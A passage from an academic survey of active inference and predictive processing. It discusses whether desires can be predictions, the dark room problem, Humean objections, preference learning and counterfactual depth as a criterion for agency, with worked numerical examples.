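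Clark has called the barest version of the theory a "desert landscape", W. V. Quine's phrase for a sparse inventory of what exists. This version contains no goals or rewards as such, only innate and learned expectations that drive both perception and action. Friston took up the phrase in "Beyond the Desert Landscape", his chapter in *Andy Clark and His Critics* (Colombo, Irvine and Stapleton, 2019). Clark thinks the theory may turn out richer than it looks, because one kind of state can play so many roles.

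This view is attractive because it measures perception, action and value on the same scale. How much the agent wants warmth and how sure it is that the heater works are both log probabilities, so it can add them together. A theory with a separate reward needs a rule for how much reward a given amount of information is worth. In the waiting game, an outcome eight rounds away is worth less to the agent than one two rounds away because the offer may disappear in the meantime, so the modellers did not need to add a parameter for impatience.

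If desires are predictions, we need to explain why they move people to act when most predictions do not. The philosopher Alex Miller Tate proposes that a motivating state has to initiate, guide and control action, and argues that a prediction can do all three if it resists revision. The mismatch between the prediction and sensory input starts the movement, the content of the prediction directs it, and the remaining mismatch corrects it along the way. But resistance to revision can't be enough, because a traveller who is certain that the train leaves at nine, whatever the timetable says, does not try to delay it until nine. The prediction also has to concern something that the person's own actions can bring about, and be connected to those actions in the right way.

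### The price of holding on to a prediction

A prediction's precision makes it resist revision, as in the example of the arm. Friston and colleagues showed the same thing with the car by gradually lowering the precision of what it had learned. At first it rocked back and forth cautiously until it had more than enough momentum. With less precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and with less still it stopped resisting gravity. They compare this to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease.

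Wiese (2017) argues in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* that the brain can hold on to the prediction only by discounting its evidence that the arm is still, as Yon and colleagues also pointed out. It has to do this before the movement starts, however reliable the evidence is. The error in the spinal cord also needs enough precision to trigger the reflex. When someone only imagines the movement, that precision is low and the muscles do nothing. The same prediction can therefore be part of intending a movement or only imagining it, depending on the precision weights.

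According to Wiese, the brain systematically misrepresents the precision of its own senses, and the error itself is useful because movement depends on it. Wiese also considers the objection that the weight given to sensory signals is merely a switch and represents nothing. He replies that the signals still get through, but in weakened form. In an experiment by Shergill and colleagues, people pressed too hard when they tried to match a force with their own finger, but did better when they used a joystick to control a robot. On Wiese's reading, they felt their own push less because the brain had weakened the signals that came with it.

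The standard explanation for why people feel their own touch less strongly is that the brain predicts the effects of its own commands and cancels them. Wiese prefers active inference partly because people who are moving also feel an experimenter's touch less strongly, and the brain has no command from which to predict that touch. The evidence from tickling is less clear. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues found that people could tickle themselves better when a robot disturbed the movement, as the standard explanation implies. Van Doorn and colleagues found no such effect when people did not notice the disturbance, which suggests that attention matters more than predictability. But when people had to watch for disturbances, even touches from outside tickled less, and Van Doorn and colleagues explained that by attention too. These results give little support to the attention explanation,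 because it can assume whatever change in attention fits each result.

People with schizophrenia weaken these signals less, match the force more accurately, and can still move. In the simulations by Brown and colleagues that Wiese discusses, the brain can also move the arm by raising the precision of its prediction without weakening the sensory signals. This reduces accuracy too, because the simulated agent had to explain the remaining mismatch and falsely inferred that an outside force was pushing back.

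Wiese leaves open whether the prediction "my arm is moving" is also a misrepresentation. Someone who wants a cup of tea but has none is not making a mistake, since desires are supposed to differ from how things are. If the prediction is like that, it isn't false, but it has the direction of fit of a desire, so the theory still contains desires and only calls them predictions. If the prediction is an ordinary belief, the brain holds a false belief before every voluntary movement. Models that compare policies avoid most of this difficulty. The agent in the cold room knows that the room is cold, and only the optimistic bias distorts its view of the present.

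### Where the priors and their precision come from

The car got its expectations from its trainers. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that people get theirs from a genetic base that upbringing adds to. But upbringing teaches people what usually happens, and someone who grew up poor may expect to stay poor while badly wanting not to. Something has to determine which learned expectations become goals.

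Friston and colleagues suggest that predictability distinguishes rewards from punishments. They describe rewards as predictable events that lead to familiar ones, and punishments, such as electric shocks to the foot, as surprises. But an animal will also learn to avoid a shock that always follows the same tone, even though the tone makes the shock predictable. To explain this, the theory needs a prior against being shocked that stays fixed however many shocks the animal receives, like the innate preference for a normal body temperature. This prior would have evolved, and it would play the role that reward plays in other theories.

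Precision raises a similar worry. If part of the brain chose which predictions to hold firm according to what the person wants, the theory would have brought desire back as an inner chooser. Critics raised a version of this objection about attention, which the theory equates with adjusting precision. They argued that people can decide what to attend to, and that a desire seems to be behind the decision. In *Predictions precision and agentive attention* (2017), Clark replies that the critics leave desire unanalysed when they should look for changing complexes of beliefs. His reply is more a programme than an explanation, because he doesn't yet specify which beliefs change precision, or how.

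Friston and colleagues do give a rule. With their settings, the precision of beliefs about policies is

$$\gamma=\frac{8}{1+\bar D}$$

where $\bar D$ is the average divergence between attainable and desired outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent is to follow each policy. No chooser is involved, because $\gamma$ follows from what the agent believes it can achieve. In the cold room, $\gamma$ comes to about 7.6 if the heaters work. If someone has disconnected them, so that every policy leaves a 5% chance of warmth, it drops to about 2.7. An agent that can reach its goal acts decisively, and one that can't has little reason to prefer any policy.

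The rule works less well for desperate hopes. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment with a 10% chance of a cure and one with no chance. If the patient prefers being cured by about 150 to 1, the equations predict a 77% chance of choosing the first treatment. If the preference rises to about 500 million to 1, that figure falls to 72%. Wanting the cure more makes the probable failure a worse mismatch with the preferred outcome, which lowers the patient's confidence in all policies. Real patients would surely take the only treatment that might work.

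*Desire and motivation in predictive processing* calls predictions that have priority over others "first priors", and proposes that affect shifts precision towards or away from particular predictions as circumstances change. A frightened patient could then hold on to an unlikely hope. But affect can only do this if it responds to what matters to the patient, and a defender of the strong thesis would have to show that this responsiveness is also nothing more than prediction.

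## The view that agency needs desires distinct from beliefs

A Humean has a simpler account of the patient who hopes for an unlikely cure. The patient believes that the treatment will probably fail and wants it to work. These are separate states, so the patient can hold both without adjusting either. Humeans disagree about whether active inference includes desires. Some think that the theory contains only predictions, and that predictions can't explain why anyone does anything. Others think that its newer models, which score policies against preferred outcomes, already contain desires under another name.

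### The dark room

If a brain's only aim were to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its input, it might do best in a dark, silent room, where nothing unpredictable happens. The *dark room problem* is to explain why people avoid such rooms. The mathematician David Mumford had the basic idea in 1992, when he compared perfect prediction to nirvana, but he didn't mean it as an objection. The philosopher Colin Klein makes it one in *What do predictive coders want?* (2016), arguing that the proposed solutions either get the facts about motivation wrong or require more computation than a brain could manage.

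Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, even though it seems an obvious reason to leave. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes Klein's description of what would happen: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." Someone who predicts this correctly has no error to reduce. Proponents of the theory can say that hunger is unexpected, if it is, but they also have to explain why it is bad.

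Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that the critics had misread the word "surprise". According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, which restates their reply, surprise always depends on a model, and an animal's model includes expectations from evolution, such as not being dehydrated. If a person's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 at any moment of the waking day, every moment in the dark room carries 3.0 nats of surprise, even if the darkness never changes. For an animal that expected darkness 99% of the time, the figure would be 0.01 nats. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) remark that a bat might be such an animal in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*.

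This reply works only if the expectation is fixed, like the prior against electric shocks. Someone who has spent a month in the dark has plenty of evidence that they live in a dark room, and an ordinary belief would change to fit that evidence.

Sun and Firestone accept that a fixed expectation would get people out of the room, but they object that it would explain anything else just as easily. They compare this explanation with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. To explain why people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them, Skinner said that they reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky replied in 1959 that "reinforcement" then no longer explained anything. In the same way, one could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Without an independent way to find out what people predict about themselves, the explanation fails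 the test of added prediction.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that saying people give to charity because they want to be charitable is no more informative than saying they do so because they expect to be. They also say that their own account is testable, because once a modeller has specified an organism's body and its initial expectations, everything it does must follow from reducing long-term error. The first point is fair, since a desire invented after the fact explains nothing either. The second has yet to be demonstrated. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone complain that their critics never say what result would count against the theory.

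### Curiosity and optimism

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent that has to keep surprise low in the long run needs to know its surroundings, so it should explore even if its errors rise for a while. Expected free energy leads to this exploration because it rewards information. They say this reward arises naturally from the mathematics, but three of the four (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley) denied this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, from the same year.

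Even if curiosity comes free, it doesn't do enough. Imagine an agent that can stay in a dark room or step out into the street, where it will see one of four scenes. The scene is always the same, but at first the agent has no idea which one it is. The agent has no preference among the five possible observations, so C gives each a probability of 0.2. With $\gamma=1$:

| Agent | $G$ of staying | $G$ of leaving | Probability of leaving |
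|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences, has not seen the street | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| No preferences, knows the street | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Prefers the street scene (0.6, the rest 0.1 each), knows the street | 2.30 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

Curiosity gives the agent a reason to leave the room, but once it knows the street, it has no more reason to go out than to stay in. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from a simulation. The agent crossed a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares, to fetch a frisbee. One of two squares held the frisbee and the other was a hole. The agent scored 99.9 out of 100 on average when it preferred the frisbee, but only 50 when it had no preferences, because falling into the hole was as informative as finding the frisbee. The paper adds that an agent without preferences would lose all sense of purpose once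 it had nothing left to learn.

People are not like that. Sun and Firestone point out that people reread poems they know by heart, and that someone who is terminally ill may take the trip they always wanted, with little time left to use better predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry in detail, and they don't say whether the long run is a day or a lifetime.

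Van de Cruys and colleagues rely on optimism instead. People expect good things, such as adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and act to bring them about. Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a *Homeostatic Room*, where a drip and a thermostat satisfy every bodily expectation. Most people would still want to leave. The defender can add that people expect to see their friends and go on hikes. But an ascetic expects a day of solitary meditation, which is also optimistic because the ascetic wants it. Sun and Firestone conclude that we can't tell which predictions are optimistic without first knowing the person's desires. A defender could avoid this by listing the predictions without calling them optimistic, but the list would look much like one of the person's desires.

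Pessimistic predictions are a harder case. Suppose someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions cause people to fulfil them, the prediction should make this person drink more, and the friends, who now predict it too, should encourage them. Van de Cruys and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the predictions with a special power to move the body are precise ones about bodily sensation. A pessimistic prediction about the evening need not be one of these. But this means that some predictions are forecasts and others set the body's targets, and a person can have one of each about the same evening. This distinction is close to the one Humeans draw between beliefs and desires.

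### One state with two jobs

Yon and colleagues extend their objection about discounted evidence, arguing that no single state could serve as belief and desire at once. A person reaching for a mug needs both to register that their hand is still at their side and to have the goal of getting it onto the mug. Klein credits Wolfgang Schwartz with a similar point: if what people perceive is their brain's best prediction, and they act by predicting the goal, they must act by hallucinating that they have already reached it.

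The evidence on reaching supports this objection. When something unexpectedly disturbs a reach, people correct the movement partway through, which they could hardly do if they had stopped perceiving it. A defender might say that the brain discounts only the signals from the muscles and still uses vision to track the hand. Yon and colleagues could accept that, because they allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, as long as others do.

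They also cite people with a drug addiction, who can expect no pleasure from the drug and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Both cases show that expecting a good result is different from being driven to act. They don't show that the drive isn't a prediction, since a person could predict taking the drug without predicting any pleasure from it.

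The philosopher David Lewis gave a more general reason for keeping beliefs and desires apart. In "Desire as Belief" (1988), he considered the proposal that wanting something just is believing that it would be good. If $V(A)$ is how much a person wants $A$, and $G$ is the proposition that $A$ would be good, the proposal says

$$V(A)=P(G)$$

In decision theory, $V(A)$ is the average value of the different ways in which $A$ might come true, weighted by their probabilities given $A$. Learning that $A$ is true doesn't change that average. The proposal therefore requires $P(G\mid A)=P(G)$ to hold whatever the person learns. Suppose a person thinks that $A$ and $G$ are independent and that each has probability 1/2, so $P(G)$ and $P(G\mid A)$ are both 1/2. If they then learn that at least one of the two is true, $P(G)$ rises to 2/3 but $P(G\mid A)$ stays at 1/2, so the equation fails.

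Active inference instead identifies wanting an outcome with expecting it, and Lewis's proof does not apply directly to that view. But the simplest version of the view fails because an outcome's probability rises to 1 once it has come about, so people would most want what they already had. The expectation that serves as desire must therefore not follow the evidence in the ordinary way.

Klein's later paper, *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), starts from this point. Klein takes from Lewis the idea that desires are contingent. People can have unusual desires or lack common ones, and in Lewis's words, "Any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). Junker and colleagues reconstruct the argument using a prediction such as "When I am thirsty, I drink water." If evidence could revise this prediction, being thirsty for a long time without drinking would count against it,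 and the person would stop expecting to drink and would not look for water. So the prediction has to resist evidence. But then a person who learns that the water is contaminated will drink it anyway.

The prediction could include the exception "unless the water is contaminated", but it would then also need exceptions for religious fasts, hunger strikes and everything else that might stop a thirsty person from drinking. Sun and Firestone ask how these exceptions could get into a prediction that nothing can revise, since nobody is born knowing about fasts. A Humean can say that the person now wants bottled water more than tap water and has kept all their other beliefs.

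Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that precision changes with circumstances, so a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily outweigh the expectation of food. They list several ways a prediction might gain precision, including innate endowment, repetition, learning from parents and peers, and doing better than expected at reducing error. But a notice on a tap can immediately change what someone does, without repetition or a run of success. Perhaps this counts as learning from others, but proponents of the theory still need to explain why the message lowers the precision of exactly the right prediction.

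Klein also worries that prediction error may be too slow. *Predictive Processing* (2020), a letter that Klein archived but didn't publish, gives the example of someone who opens their front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the brain's guess was wrong, the brain has to keep guessing. If the signal encodes the whole difference between the guess and the elephant, it could have encoded the elephant instead, and the brain wouldn't have needed to send the guess. Prediction error is attractive as a code because it is economical, but it may take too long when an animal has to act quickly, as animals often do. Klein grants that giving up speed for economy can be worthwhile, for example in motor control, but says that each case needs its own argument.

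### Desires in the models that score policies

Most of these objections concern a system with one kind of prediction. Yon and colleagues noticed that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions might restore the distinction between beliefs and desires, but said that nobody had taken that step. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) take it in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. They separate models of motor control, like the model of the arm, which don't need desires, from models of decisions. They argue that decision models have terms for both what an agent wants and how strongly it wants it, even though everything in the mathematics is called a belief.

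They illustrate this by simulating an agent that leaves a dark room to seek either information or a reward. In the street example, an agent that is only curious and one that likes the view will both probably go out before they know the street. Once they know it, the curious agent is indifferent, while the other still leaves 86% of the time. In everyday speech, "wanting to go out" covers both motives, but the model predicts when they will lead to different choices.

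Junker and colleagues sharpen this division by distinguishing *optimistic* from *preference* predictive processing. In the optimistic kind, the agent has stubborn predictions that things will go well and acts to make them true, as in the simulation of the car with a prior belief that it would park on the hill. In the preference kind, which they date to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, the agent compares the likely results of each policy with the outcomes it prefers. They think the optimistic kind radically revises ordinary psychology and can't explain everything about action, and they argue that the preference kind is Humean.

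Their argument depends on the agent using C as a benchmark for choosing policies, and on C staying the same when the agent's beliefs about its surroundings change. They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores, finds only blue, and correctly concludes that its world is blue. It still prefers red, so it passes the test of divergence.

One objection is that the creators of these models say otherwise. In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describe an agent's preference for a course of action as "simply a belief about what it expects to do". Junker and colleagues reply that a Bayesian belief is only a probability distribution, and that it gets a direction of fit only from how the rest of the system uses it. This seems right. A shopping list and an inventory can have the same format, but people use the list to decide what to buy and the inventory to record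 what they have.

But the argument depends on which model one chooses. In the version by Parr and Friston that puts C inside the generative model, the agent's preferences shift its forecasts towards what it prefers. Suppose the agent has learned that only 1% of what it sees will be red, and C gives red a probability of 0.9. By the same square-root rule as in the cold room, it will believe that it has a 23% chance of seeing red next. Its belief still differs from its preference, but now depends on it. A Humean could call this wishful thinking, which people also do, but the agent would do it every time, as part of how it plans.

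A model that scores policies also has an answer to the problem of the contaminated water. Suppose C gives being refreshed 0.9, staying thirsty 0.099 and being ill 0.001. The agent first believes that the water will refresh it with a probability of 0.999 and make it ill otherwise. After reading a notice, it believes that the water will make it ill with a probability of 0.9. With $\gamma=1$:

| | $G$ of drinking | $G$ of waiting | Probability of drinking |
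|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 0.10 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| After the notice | 5.90 | 2.31 | 0.03 |

The agent stops drinking, although C is the same in both rows, because it has revised an ordinary belief about what drinking leads to. It needs no list of exceptions, since breaking a fast or a hunger strike would enter the calculation as another consequence of drinking. Klein's dilemma therefore has much less force against these models than against a bare prediction like "When I am thirsty, I drink water". This answer is Humean, though, because it separates the belief about the water from the preference for being well.

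### Learning what to prefer

Not every change in what people want is a change of belief about consequences. They grow tired of a favourite dish and acquire a taste for olives. If C never changes, the model leaves this out, but Sajid, Ball and colleagues give a rule for changing it. Their agent learns its preferences by counting, in the same way that it learns what to expect. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, write the rule as

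$$c_i \leftarrow c_i+\alpha\,r_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the count for outcome $i$, $r_i$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The preferred probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total of all counts. An agent with equal initial counts starts with no preferences and comes to prefer whatever happens to it most.

On the frozen lake, this can be the hole. Suppose the agent starts with a count of 1 for the hole and 1 for the frisbee, then falls into the hole seven times and finds the frisbee three times. With $\alpha=1$ the counts are 8 and 4, so the hole has a preferred probability of 0.67. If the agent can then choose where to end up, $G$ is 0.41 for the hole and 1.10 for the frisbee. At $\gamma=2$ it picks the hole 80% of the time, which raises the hole's count further. Junker and colleagues report that an agent in the published simulations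 learned to seek out obstacles that it met more often than the goal. Sajid, Ball and colleagues accept that an agent's learned niche may look perverse to anyone who expects it to maximise reward.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tested the rule on larger lakes. The agent first learned how its world worked by moving at random. They then fixed that knowledge and let the agent learn preferences over 50 episodes without any reward. When the lake stayed the same, the agent settled into a small part of it and became increasingly confident that it preferred being there. When the lake kept changing, the agent kept exploring. They count this as adaptive, and for some purposes it may be, but an agent that stays in one small patch because that is where it has been is an instance of the dark-room problem. They don't claim that the rule always leads to good preferences, and they mention kleptomania as a learned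 preference that conflicts with a person's objective goals.

Junker and colleagues imagine the same agent in an Italian village with a single restaurant. It orders at random and keeps a tally of what it eats. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, begins to favour it, and ends up eating it every night because it believes it is a spaghetti eater. A real diner can dislike a dish after one bite, but this agent can register only what it has eaten, not whether the food tasted bad.

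The larger difficulty is that a single rule for beliefs and preferences tends to make them agree. The agent in the blue world shows how much depends on its starting counts:

| | Starting counts (red, blue) | Share of red after seeing blue 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about what it will see | 1, 1 | 1% |
| Weakly held preference for red | 9, 1 | 8% |
| Strongly held preference for red | 9,000, 1,000 | 89% |

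An agent with a weakly held preference for red soon comes to prefer blue. A strongly held preference lasts, so beliefs and preferences can differ for a long time even under one learning rule. But the same counts that keep a hundred sights of blue from changing the preference much also limit the effect of a single terrible meal, which would lower it only from 90% to 89.99%. Klein's dilemma therefore recurs for preferences. Raising the learning rate only for terrible meals would require the agent to have some way to recognize which meals were terrible.

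Junker and colleagues conclude that defenders have to choose between two options. They can keep one rule of Bayesian learning for everything and fail to explain how people come to like one thing while expecting another, or they can let preferences change by a separate rule, perhaps borrowed from theories of reward, and accept that the mind contains more than beliefs. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes a common alternative that avoids the choice for many practical purposes. The modeller fixes preferences over observations, such as receiving food, and the agent learns by counting which states produce those observations. It can then learn to seek out new places and give up old ones, as it did with the contaminated tap. However, its fixed preferences are still desires in Junker and colleagues' sense, and defenders still have to explain where they come from.

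### Desire as a belief about feeling better

Van de Cruys and colleagues don't accept that a state must be either a belief or a desire. They describe direction of fit as "a constant negotiation". A child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz may work hard to live up to that opinion. If she keeps doing badly, she revises it, and what had worked as a goal turns into a belief. They add that people often find out what they value by watching their own behaviour. This is true to life, and it's awkward for anyone who thinks that goals are fixed. A Humean can explain the example more easily, by saying that the child had both a belief about her ability and a wish to be good at maths, and that she lost the belief but may well still have the wish.

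Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, offers a more detailed way to do without the dichotomy. Krupnik agrees with the critics that people feel desire. Earlier work in active inference had proposed that feelings track how quickly errors are falling. If errors fall faster than before, the person feels better and becomes more confident in the policies they are following. If the improvement slows, they feel worse. Krupnik adds a further belief, a conscious expectation of feeling better, and calls it *raw desire*. In a particular situation, it becomes a desire for a particular thing. On this account, a person's desire for a sweet is fundamentally a desire to feel better, and the sweet is a means to that.

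This would help explain how one thing can matter more than another, since every policy affects the same feeling. It also limits desire to some systems. A bacterium's sensors drive its movement directly, so it can't delay its response, whereas a honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying off. Krupnik calls this delay *deferred action* and thinks conscious desire develops during it, as the agent finds out how it feels about its options. Habitual actions involve no such delay and need no desire. The proposal therefore passes the test of exclusion more clearly than a theory on which anything that keeps its form has goals.

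Krupnik applies it to the cases that Yon and colleagues raised. Someone who compulsively washes their hands predicts clean hands, gets brief relief from washing, and so becomes more confident in washing. According to Krupnik, they can't defer washing for long enough to consider not doing it, whereas people with depression defer action too much. This fits the standard treatments, which train people with compulsions to hold back and encourage people with depression to act, but therapists already used those treatments before Krupnik's account. Krupnik also notes that nobody has yet simulated deferred action. There seem to be no data on whether the brain network that Krupnik links to raw desire becomes active before a particular desire does, though a brain imaging study could test this.

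The proposal has more trouble with cases where beliefs and desires diverge. Krupnik describes a hungry person who finds the fridge empty and decides to wait until lunch. They know that they will feel worse before they feel better, and Krupnik says that they are "predicting/desiring" the drop in mood. They are certainly predicting it, but most people in that position would say that they don't want to feel worse and are putting up with it. Similarly, Krupnik concludes that people with depression desire inaction, although many of them say that they want to get up and can't. A person could accurately believe that they will feel bad and still wish that the belief were false.

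This disagreement has continued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, where *Predictive processing* (van Lieshout, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using expected free energy to study motivation. It calls the epistemic value intrinsic and the expected log preference extrinsic. Friston is one of the four authors. The division is useful because an experimenter can vary the two values separately, as Smith and colleagues did with the dark room. But it does not settle the Humean's question, because the extrinsic value of an outcome depends on C, and an agent can be right about everything it will observe whatever C is.

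## The view that agency begins with modelling what one could do

According to a third view, agency requires *counterfactual depth*, the extent to which a system's model represents what the system would observe under actions it does not take. The agent in the cold room works out how warm it would probably get if it stayed put, used the weak heater or used the strong one, and then does only one of these. The oil drop also keeps its surprise low, but on this view it isn't an agent because it doesn't work out what would happen under different actions.

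Friston defends this view in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, the essay with the oil drop. The argument has four steps:

1. A system that persists keeps returning to the same states, so on average it minimises surprise.
2. The consequences of an action come after it, so a system can infer them only if its model covers the future.
3. A system with such a model selects the action after which it expects the least surprise.
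4. Its behaviour then has a purpose, and the system is an agent.

The first step, which describes systems as performing inference, applies to everything that persists. Friston accepts that this includes natural selection, because the equation for the spread of successful types has the same form as the Kalman filter, an engineering method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. If inference were enough for agency, evolution would be an agent. Friston excludes it because natural selection acts on organisms that already exist. A planner, by contrast, can model several possible futures and reject the bad ones without living through them.

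The essay mainly contrasts a virus with a vegan. A virus responds adaptively, and one can describe its behaviour as inference, but it has no model of where its actions will lead. A vegan has such a model and can turn down a dish before tasting it. Friston adds that the two differ in how long they take to return to the same state. He drinks a latte in the park every morning and goes to midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus is unlikely to survive a year. But a long cycle isn't enough to make something an agent, since Halley's comet returns about every 76 years and doesn't plan.

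Friston also concludes that a system that models the consequences of its actions is conscious. This is a much larger claim, and the claim about agency doesn't depend on it. The agent in the cold room needs only some arithmetic about three options, and few people would call it conscious.

### Predicting without comparing

Two other papers try to narrow active inference to something that pendulums don't do. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, begin with the *Markov blanket*, a statistical boundary around a system. The inside and the outside influence each other only through the states that make up this boundary, as a cell and its surroundings do through the cell's membrane. One can describe anything with such a boundary as engaged in active inference, including two pendulums that affect each other's swing. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this *mere* active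 inference. In *adaptive* active inference, the system can also change how its sensing and acting are coupled to its environment. An animal can do this by turning its head, but a pendulum can't alter how it responds to a push.

In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) require more than this for agency. They imagine three creatures, each with a richer model than the last.

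The first creature resembles the bacterium *E. coli*. Its model contains a fixed expectation of plentiful nutrients, and it compares each mismatch with the one before. If the mismatch has shrunk, the creature keeps swimming in the same direction. If it has grown, the creature tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It can't tell a real decline from a brief dip, so noise in its receptors may send it tumbling out of a rich patch.

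The second creature has a molecular clock and a higher level of processing that tracks slow changes. Its surroundings get colder and thicker every night, which makes swimming take more energy, and it gradually shifts its most energy-intensive chemistry to the warm hours. It gets ready for the day at its usual time, even on mornings that turn out to be cold. It predicts the future and acts on its predictions, but it never compares one course of action with another. If someone moved it from a European winter to an Australasian summer, it would be out of step until its model slowly adjusted.

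The third creature can compare possible situations. Suppose that sunlight dries out its food, which makes tumbling risky on a sunny day. The creature simulates tumbling in a sunny world and in a shady one, judges which is more like the actual world, and keeps to the shade if it is the sunny one. If it can't tell, it can first act to find out. Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for creatures of this kind. They also use "counterfactual" more broadly than Friston, who applies it only to the future consequences of action. They include working out, after a bad decision, what would have happened otherwise.

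The bacterium-like creature probably meets Kirchhoff and colleagues' condition, since tumbling changes what it senses next, but it doesn't meet this one. Real bacteria might. Corcoran and colleagues say they would count *E. coli* as cognitive if an experiment showed it seeking information in order to plan its later swims, but not if a simpler mechanism explained the same behaviour.

Corcoran and colleagues build on the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, but he thinks that cognition shades gradually into other biological processes, and he credits bacteria with "proto-cognition" at most. They object that this label leaves it unclear whether bacteria lack some ingredient of cognition or merely have less cognition. They concede that a gradual scale would be better if sophisticated thought emerges simply from more layers of the kind the second creature has.

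Counterfactual depth passes the test of exclusion because it rules out the oil drop, the thermostat and the simulated car from 2009, which followed one expected path and had no representation of its own actions. But it can't be sufficient for having a goal. A flood model can show what would happen if engineers opened each of five sluice gates, but it has no preferences among the outcomes. The agent in the cold room has a goal because it also has the preferences in C.

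### From surprise now to surprise expected later

The third step in Friston's argument is the weakest. He supports it with a reductio, arguing that systems can't exist if they select actions that don't minimise surprise, because existing entails minimising surprise. But keeping surprise low from moment to moment can conflict with minimising the surprise one expects later.

Suppose a fish lives in a pool that will dry up in three days. If it stays, its surprise will be 0.1 nats a day until then and 5 nats a day afterwards, or 20.3 nats over a week. If it wriggles across the mud to a deeper pool, its surprise will be 5 nats on the first day and 0.1 on each of the other six, or 5.6 in total. A fish that minimised its surprise at every moment would stay and die. Fish that cross the mud live longer, but an inherited reflex to leave when the water gets warm would get them across as well as a forecast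 would. The reductio therefore shows at most that the actions of a surviving system tend to turn out well, not that the system chose them by comparing futures.

A second difficulty concerns what "expected surprise" means. Friston equates it with uncertainty and infers that agents act to resolve uncertainty. Average surprise is the same as entropy only if one set of probabilities does two jobs, weighting the observations and measuring how surprising each one is. An agent that plans has two sets, its forecast and its preferences, so its expected surprise is

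$$-\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\ln C(o)$$

This quantity gives no credit for information. The clear thermometer and the fogged one, for which the agent's forecasts were the same, show this:

| Thermometer | Expected surprise | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Fogged | 1.204 | 0.082 | 1.122 |

An agent that minimised expected surprise would have no preference between a clear thermometer and an unclear one. An active inference agent prefers the clear one only because it minimises expected free energy, which subtracts information gain from expected surprise.

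Millidge and colleagues trace the subtraction to a single term. Their own extension of free energy into the future keeps two properties of the original. It measures the divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its model, and it is an upper bound on surprise. To construct it, they keep the terms of ordinary free energy, make them depend on a policy, and average over the observations that the agent predicts. The result and the expected free energy are

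$$F_{\text{future}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,s)\right]$$

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln q(s\mid\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,s)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over what the agent predicts and $\tilde p$ is its model biased towards what it prefers. The first line contains the agent's belief about the state after the observation, and the second contains its belief before it. Subtracting one line from the other gives

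$$F_{\text{future}}(\pi)-G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln\frac{q(s\mid o,\pi)}{q(s\mid\pi)}\right]$$

which is the expected information gain. This is never negative, so if the agent's inference is accurate, expected free energy lies below expected surprise. An agent can then lower it by seeking information without making its observations any less surprising, as happens with the clear thermometer.

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that their own quantity discourages exploration, because they can write it with information gain as a penalty. In the thermometer example, though, the remaining term falls by exactly as much as that penalty rises, so the agent is merely indifferent to exploring.

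### Attempts to close the gap

Millidge and colleagues worked with separate time steps, and they allow that the continuous physics behind the free energy principle might supply the missing connection. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had already used that physics to derive expected free energy as an upper bound on surprise. The two results don't contradict each other, because the 2019 bound applies to the surprise of the system's own future states, whereas Millidge and colleagues discuss the surprise of its observations.

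*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) argues instead from the probabilities of whole paths. For one idealised class of systems, whose own states don't fluctuate at random, the most likely paths "will look as if they are maximising expected information gain" while minimising expected cost. This describes the system's behaviour from outside. A system could follow such a path without representing any of the paths it doesn't follow, but the third step requires a system that does represent them.

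*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a forum post, defends the principle against a critic but calls the move from beliefs about the present to beliefs about the future unconvincing. It treats active inference as a theory of agency that the free energy principle inspired but does not imply.

Since 2025, Nuijten and colleagues have worked in the opposite direction, starting from the epistemic priors that led their T-maze agent to the cue. They prove that the free energy of a model with these priors equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a complexity term and a constant. One can therefore write planning as ordinary free energy minimisation.

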